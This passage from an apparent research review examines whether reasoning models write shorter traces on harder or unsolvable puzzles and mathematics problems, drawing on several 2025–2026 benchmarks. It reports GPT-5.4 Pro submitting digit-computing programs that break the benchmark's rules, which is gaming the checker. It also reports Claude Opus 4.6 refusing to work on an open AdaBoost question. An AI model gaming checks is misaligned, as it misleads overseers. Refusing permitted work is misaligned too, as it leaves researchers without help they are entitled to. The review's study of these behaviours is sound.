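Kaiser and colleagues therefore looked at wrong answers, which should be short if models were abandoning puzzles early. But wrong answers were 1.23 times as long as right ones, so the researchers conclude that early abandonment can't be the only reason for the low values of κ. They are right to be cautious, because wrong answers come disproportionately from large puzzles, where even a trace that stops early may be longer than a successful trace on a small puzzle.

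The comparison also leaves out capped runs, which make up most of some models' failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished only 77% of its runs within the 32,768-token limit, which included the prompt, and 97% of the finished runs were right. About nine in ten of its failures were capped runs. Including them would probably raise the ratio, so leaving them out doesn't weaken the case against early quitting.

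The bigger limitation is that CogniLoad wasn't hard enough for the best models. GPT-5 solved 92% of the puzzles and o3 solved 89%, so neither failed often, and neither had a range of sizes where it always failed. MiMo-7B-RL solved 6% and averaged 2,048 tokens, the fewest of any model, and almost none of its runs hit the limit. Quick failure therefore seems to occur, but it wasn't typical.

### DeepSeek V3.2 surrenders late

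If giving up shortens traces, traces in which a model writes that it is giving up should be short. *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) has the data to check this. The benchmark has six kinds of grid puzzle whose solutions depend on the layout of the whole board, such as drawing a single closed loop or joining islands with bridges. It includes 50 puzzles of each kind at each of three difficulty levels. Every puzzle has a solution, and the answers are short.

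The researchers studied the traces of DeepSeek V3.2, the best of the models they tested that show their thinking. They used GPT-5-mini to give each trace up to three of 11 labels, with supporting excerpts they could check. One label, explicit surrender, marked traces in which the model gave up, asked for a solver program or wrote that it could not proceed. In the main analysis, which left out the loop puzzle, 76% of failed traces had this label. On Undead, a puzzle about placing monsters among mirrors, 70% of failed traces had it, compared with about 1% of successful ones.

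Over all 900 traces, the token counts were:

| Outcome | Traces | Mean tokens | Median tokens | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 308 | 21,801 | 18,368 | 12,174 |
| Failed without surrender | 128 | 34,632 | 34,924 | 15,423 |
| Failed with surrender | 464 | 42,425 | 42,326 | 8,713 |

The shortest trace with a surrender had 22,305 tokens, more than the median successful one. DeepSeek V3.2 often gave up, but never quickly.

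Maniparambil and colleagues argue that surrender results from failure rather than causing it. They think the reasoning goes wrong first, and the model then works on for a long time and surrenders as it nears its token limit. Their evidence is that there are no short surrenders and that the lengths vary little. They also say these traces cluster near the limit, which is puzzling because their stated limit is 100,000 tokens and the average is less than half of that. If 100,000 was the real limit, the model gave up with most of its tokens unused. The narrow spread would then fit a habit of stopping after roughly 40,000 tokens without success, which would make token use level off on hopeless puzzles rather than fall.

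Their experiments support part of this account. They gave the model about the first 15% of a correct solution, inserted an error in some versions, and let it continue. Starting it on a wrong path lowered accuracy by 20.8 percentage points on the bridge puzzle and 11.3 on Undead. A single broken rule lowered it by about 11 points on both. Repeated lines of reasoning had no significant effect, even though they were far more common than broken rules in failed traces. So early mistakes do cause failures. But the researchers didn't report whether the inserted errors also made surrender more likely, which their argument requires.

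One of their own observations fits the argument badly. On Galaxies, the share of traces that committed to a wrong path was highest on the hard puzzles, at 24%. They call this moderate and attribute it to the model surrendering before it makes meaningful commitments. Surrendering sounds more like judging the puzzle too difficult than like reasoning that has gone wrong, even if it comes after more than 20,000 tokens.

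Such a judgement would have been too pessimistic for some of these puzzles. DeepSeek V3.2 gave up on 68% of the easy Galaxies puzzles and all the medium ones, and it solved only 1.3% across the three levels. It solved 29.3% when given the same grids as rows of comma-separated numbers. At least some of the puzzles were therefore feasible for the model, although more thinking about the original version might not have helped.

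The results are also relevant to whether models stop because they wrongly believe they have finished. One of the 11 labels was for claiming that a solution is correct without checking it properly. The researchers left this label and three others out of their main figures because these labels were rare or showed no clear trend with difficulty. This model seems to fail much more often by openly giving up than by wrongly believing it has finished.

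Maniparambil and colleagues caution that their token comparison doesn't fully separate surrender from difficulty, since harder puzzles led to both more surrenders and longer traces. They could separate the two by comparing traces that end in surrender on the same kind of puzzle at the medium and hard levels. DeepSeek V3.2 is also one of the models whose traces rarely shortened in the study by Berdoz and colleagues, so we can't use its long surrenders to explain why GPT-5 spent 5,402 tokens on a large Galaxies grid. GPT-5's own traces might explain it, but OpenAI hides them.

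### How far each study tested beyond the collapse

The studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because few of them could have detected a fall.

| Study | Range of difficulty | Token limit | Tested past the collapse? | Token use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estermann and Wattenhofer | Many sizes of one puzzle | Not stated | Yes | Fell in one of four models |
| Shojaee and colleagues | Many sizes of four puzzles | 64,000 for most models | Yes | Fell in most experiments |
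| Zhang and colleagues | 30 variants of 40 questions | 20,480 | Unclear | Rose overall |
| Berdoz and colleagues | Four levels of 21 puzzles | Apparently 65,536 for Kimi | By one level in 37 of 84 cases | Average rose, but 29 of 84 cases fell |
| Kaiser and colleagues | 20 to 250 statements | 32,768 with the prompt | Not for the best models | Higher in wrong answers |
| Maniparambil and colleagues | Three levels of six puzzles | 100,000 | By one level on two puzzles | Higher on harder puzzles |

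Tests that stop where accuracy collapses will mostly show traces getting longer, whether or not they would shorten on harder puzzles. Averaging over many puzzles can also hide shortening, because long attempts on puzzles just beyond a model's ability can outweigh short attempts on much harder ones. But stopping too early doesn't explain every case. QwQ's traces didn't shorten even on Tents grids far larger than any it could solve. On puzzles that DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 had already stopped solving, their traces shortened only mildly, with one steep exception.

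GPT-5 is the most useful model for a follow-up because it both persisted and stopped early on puzzles it couldn't solve. Running it many times on every size of Galaxies between 7 by 7 and 15 by 15 would show whether all its attempts get gradually shorter or more and more of them end almost immediately.

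## Unsolved mathematics problems in 2026

Puzzle studies mostly stop near the size where accuracy collapses, but unsolved mathematics problems are already past that point for most models. Wang, Motwani and colleagues released *HorizonMath*, a benchmark of such problems, in March 2026 and later expanded it from 101 problems to 113. The DeepSeek V4 Pro averages cited earlier come from this benchmark.

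Many of the problems ask for a closed form, an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only compute digit by digit. The prompt gives the first few digits. A program compares the model's formula with a much more precise value. A language model then rejects formulas that break the rules, for example by computing the digits numerically or tuning coefficients to match them. Other problems ask for a construction that beats the best published one, such as an error-correcting code or an arrangement of points, and a program checks the construction directly.

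*HorizonMath* sorts its problems into four levels of solvability. Level 0, the easiest, has ten problems with known solutions. Level 1 problems are likely to be solvable with known techniques or near-term AI, and level 2 problems may need new ideas. Level 3 problems are "possibly unsolvable" according to the code repository and "likely unsolvable" according to the project page. The first release had 23 problems at level 1, 60 at level 2 and 8 at level 3.

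Each model normally made one attempt at each problem, at its highest effort setting. Open models could write up to 128,000 tokens, and closed models had the largest output limit available.

### Token use at the four levels

These are the average output tokens, including the final answer:

| Model | Level 0, all runs | Level 0, failed runs | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84,300 | 101,700 | 81,900 | 81,600 | 73,900 |
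| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62,800 | 79,100 | 63,500 | 61,800 | 54,800 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26,800 | 31,300 | 24,300 | 22,100 | 19,900 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 34,900 | not given | 51,200 | 40,900 | 26,900 |
| GLM 5.1 | 56,100 | 65,600 | 67,900 | 59,500 | 59,400 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59,200 | 60,900 | 53,700 | 60,600 | 64,100 |

Only three runs above level 0 succeeded, all by GPT-5.4 Pro at level 1, so the other models need only one column for each level above 0.

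On failed runs, token use fell by 27% in Claude, 31% in DeepSeek and 36% in Gemini between level 0 and level 3. More than half of each fall came between levels 0 and 1. From level 1 to level 3, token use fell by 10%, 14% and 18% respectively. The high averages at level 0 come from only seven failed runs per model, because each model solved three of the ten problems at that level.

GPT-5.4 Pro's average token count rose at level 1 and had almost halved by level 3. It solved no problems at levels 2 or 3, so the 34% drop between them comes entirely from failed runs. The steepest fall was in an OpenAI model, as it was with o3-mini on Apple's puzzles and GPT-5 on Simon Tatham's. GLM used about the same number of tokens at levels 2 and 3, and Kimi's average rose from level 1 onwards.

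Chance could explain some of the smaller falls. If individual runs have a standard deviation of 20,000 tokens, the difference between the averages for the 23 level 1 problems and the 8 level 3 problems in the first release would have a standard error of about 8,200 tokens. Claude's average fell by 8,000 tokens between those levels and DeepSeek's by 8,700. Several models falling together is only partial evidence against chance, because they all attempted the same problems. A few level 3 problems that tend to get short answers would lower every model's average.

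The token limit is a less likely explanation because these averages cover all attempts. A capped run by an open model still counts for about 128,000 tokens, so more capped runs at level 3 would have raised the average.

Wrong runs were still longer than right ones in all seven models for which the researchers give both figures, from 1.3 times as long in GPT-5.4 Pro to 3.4 times in GLM. This also holds within level 0, the problems that people had already solved, where Claude's three successes averaged about 44,000 tokens and its seven failures 101,700. Those failures were also longer on average than Claude's failures on unsolved problems.

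### Does faster switching mean less effort?

Counts of how often the open models switched strategy make it possible to test the reading that Wang, Motwani and colleagues prefer, in which models drop lines of reasoning faster on hard problems and so spend less effort overall. The table gives the switches per 1,000 tokens, with the change in token use between the two hardest levels:

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Change in tokens, level 2 to 3 |
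|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.16 | 1.28 | 1.39 | 1.81 | −11% |
| GLM 5.1 | 1.04 | 1.37 | 1.69 | 3.00 | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.45 | 1.55 | 1.86 | 3.41 | +6% |

All three models switched more often at level 3 than at level 2, which fits this reading, but of these three only DeepSeek also wrote less. Its switching rose the least, while switching became much more frequent in GLM and Kimi. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro also wrote less at level 3, but their full traces are hidden, so nobody can tell whether they switched more.

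Even DeepSeek apparently tried more approaches per problem at level 3 than at level 2, though it spent less time on each. Multiplying its switching rate by its average length gives roughly 86 switches per problem at level 2 and 99 at level 3. This looks more like an unsuccessful search than a decision to stop searching.

The switch counts are also fairly crude because they rely on keywords from *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), and a keyword can mark either a real change of strategy or a habit of phrasing. A model looking for a closed form may try dozens of small variations on one formula, and the count could treat each as a new strategy. The same paper has some evidence that abandoned approaches do harm. Across ten reasoning models, the share of steps in abandoned branches predicted wrong answers better than trace length did, and removing failed branches from traces improved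 accuracy.

A check for repeated strings of words found loops in 1.0% of DeepSeek's responses, 0.9% of GLM's and none of Kimi's. This rules out word-for-word repetition as a major cause of the long traces, though a model could still return to the same idea in new words.

### Underthinking

The idea that models abandon promising approaches before working them out goes back to Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), who call it underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. Despite the name, underthinking makes traces longer. In wrong answers, the models they studied used 225% more tokens than in right ones and switched approach far more often. Underthinking alone therefore doesn't explain why a trace would get shorter.

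Frequent switching could also mean that a model has no good approach to stay with. To separate the two, Wang, Liu and colleagues split wrong responses into separate approaches and had two other models judge whether each could lead to the known correct answer. If an approach passed, they counted everything after it as wasted:

underthinking score = average of (1 − tokens up to the end of the first correct approach / total tokens)

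One 7,681-token response had a workable approach in its first 411 tokens, which gave it a score of 0.95. A response with no correct approach scores zero.

More than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one approach that the judges passed. In tests, however, the judges also passed about 18% of approaches known to be wrong. If those errors are independent, a response with six wrong approaches has about a 70% chance of containing at least one that passes. Some responses had many more than six, so the true share of wrong responses containing a correct approach could be much lower.

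This test can't be used on unsolved problems because the judges need the correct answer, so it could work only on the ten level 0 problems. When DeepSeek drops an approach at level 3, it may be leaving a promising idea too early or sensibly moving on from a bad one. Wang, Liu and colleagues also improved accuracy on competition mathematics by making words that introduce a new approach less probable. If the same change led DeepSeek to solve more level 0 problems, that would be some evidence that it had been switching too soon.

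### "I'm going to fail"

One of DeepSeek's failed traces resembles what we would expect from a model that has learned to give up. The level 2 problem asks for a formula for the volume of the space around a particular knot. DeepSeek tries several combinations of values of one special function, and none gives the right number. It writes that it needs to accept that it can't find the answer, considers a different kind of formula, and then writes "I'm going to fail. But I must output something." It submits yet another formula and calls it a guess.

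DeepSeek's output labels the answer a guess, so this isn't false confidence. The output also doesn't claim that no formula exists, as it might if the model had recognised the task as infeasible. But the excerpt doesn't show that DeepSeek stopped early, because the researchers don't include the trace's length. An earlier model, DeepSeek V3.2, gave up on grid puzzles only after long traces.

The researchers also noticed hints of time pressure in this trace and others, although neither the problem nor the system prompt mentions a time limit. A limit or penalty on length during training could have taught the model to write this way. The model might also have picked up the phrasing from human writing about exams. The traces alone aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

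### What else differs between the levels

The fall in token use is evidence of a response to difficulty only if the levels measure difficulty. The researchers assigned the levels using their own judgement, and most models' results can't confirm the ordering, because a model that solves nothing above level 0 does equally badly at levels 1, 2 and 3. The best support for the ordering comes from GPT-5.6 Sol Max, which solved seven problems at level 0, three each at levels 1 and 2, and none at level 3. Individual problems can still be hard to place. For example, the *HorizonMath* dataset puts the knot problem from the DeepSeek trace at level 2 and the same question about a different knot at level 3.

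Problems that seem hard to an expert or a computer program may not make a model write more. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) compared two families of logic formulas, one much harder than the other for standard solver programs. The reasoning model Nemotron 3 Ultra used a median of 8,385 tokens on the harder family and 9,998 on the easier one, counting only runs that finished. *GIM* (2026) instead fitted a difficulty score to each task statistically and found that average token use grew steadily with that score. That average combines many models, so it could hide a fall in a few of them.

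The levels also contain different types of problem. In the first release, all ten level 0 problems asked for closed forms, level 1 consisted mostly of constructions, and level 3 had seven closed forms and one construction. The drop in failed-run length between levels 0 and 1 could therefore come from the change from closed forms to constructions. Comparing level 0 with level 3 mostly avoids this, but those are the two levels with the fewest problems.

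Closed-form problems, unlike constructions, also offer a shortcut. A model can break the rules by submitting a program that computes the digits numerically, which may be much easier than finding a formula. The rule checker rejected 43 answers from GPT-5.4 Pro that matched the digits, compared with 13 from Claude and 10 from Gemini. If GPT-5.4 Pro often took this shortcut at level 3, its traces could be short there because it was doing an easier task, which might explain part of the steepest fall in the table. The researchers give only total rejections for each model, and a breakdown by level would help to test this idea.

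A problem's fame also makes a short trace harder to interpret. Level 3 includes the two Feigenbaum constants from chaos theory and the Euler–Mascheroni constant, for which mathematicians have long lacked a closed form. A model may know this before it starts, and the prompt for the Euler–Mascheroni constant mentions it. Either that knowledge or a judgment that the attempt is going badly could shorten the trace.

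Claude Opus 4.6 reacted to a problem's reputation in at least one case. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes giving several models an open question about AdaBoost, a machine-learning algorithm. Claude regularly refused to work on the question because it recognised it as open, and the same difficulty arose with every model used. Follow-up messages telling the models to keep going led to no real progress. A different way of working with the models eventually produced a counterexample that settled the question, so the models could contribute more than their refusals suggested.

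To separate the effect of a problem's reputation from that of its difficulty, an experimenter could define the problem's famous constant by an unfamiliar but equivalent integral and leave out its name. If the reasoning traces got longer, the model had probably been stopping partly because it recognised the problem. If they stayed short, reputation would be a less likely cause of the early stopping.

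### Later models and agents that keep working

The level-by-level table doesn't include the newer models in the revised study. The researchers give only overall averages for those models, such as 37,100 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol Max and 48,400 for Kimi K3, which don't show whether either model writes less on the hardest problems.

More recent tests on open problems use agents that continue until they succeed or run out of resources. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models 68 open conjectures, most of them posed by Paul Erdős. The models had to write proofs that a computer could check, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per conjecture. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures within the budget, and its other 66 attempts reached the spending limit.

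The setup makes the agent continue until it settles the conjecture or reaches a limit. Although the spending looks like the opposite of giving up, it therefore doesn't show how long GPT-6 Astra would have worked if it could have chosen when to stop. The agents also had a tool that showed their remaining budget, information that Apple's prompts, for example, did not include.

These experiments give some idea of what models might lose by stopping early. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on conjectures about integer sequences, most of which had probably received little attention. The share that models solved rose by only about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, but it showed no clear plateau at the $200 limit.

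Further attempts were less productive on the Erdős conjectures. GPT-6 Astra settled three more in these attempts, many of which had larger budgets, but it completed 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures without settling any. A model that stopped early on problems like these would have saved a lot of money without missing any solutions.

The amount of work can also vary a lot between attempts at the same problem. GPT-6 Astra settled one conjecture in all six of its attempts, at costs ranging from $47 to $271. Some of that variation may come from differences in the agent's setup, but it is still a reason for caution about the HorizonMath averages, which mostly rest on one run per problem.
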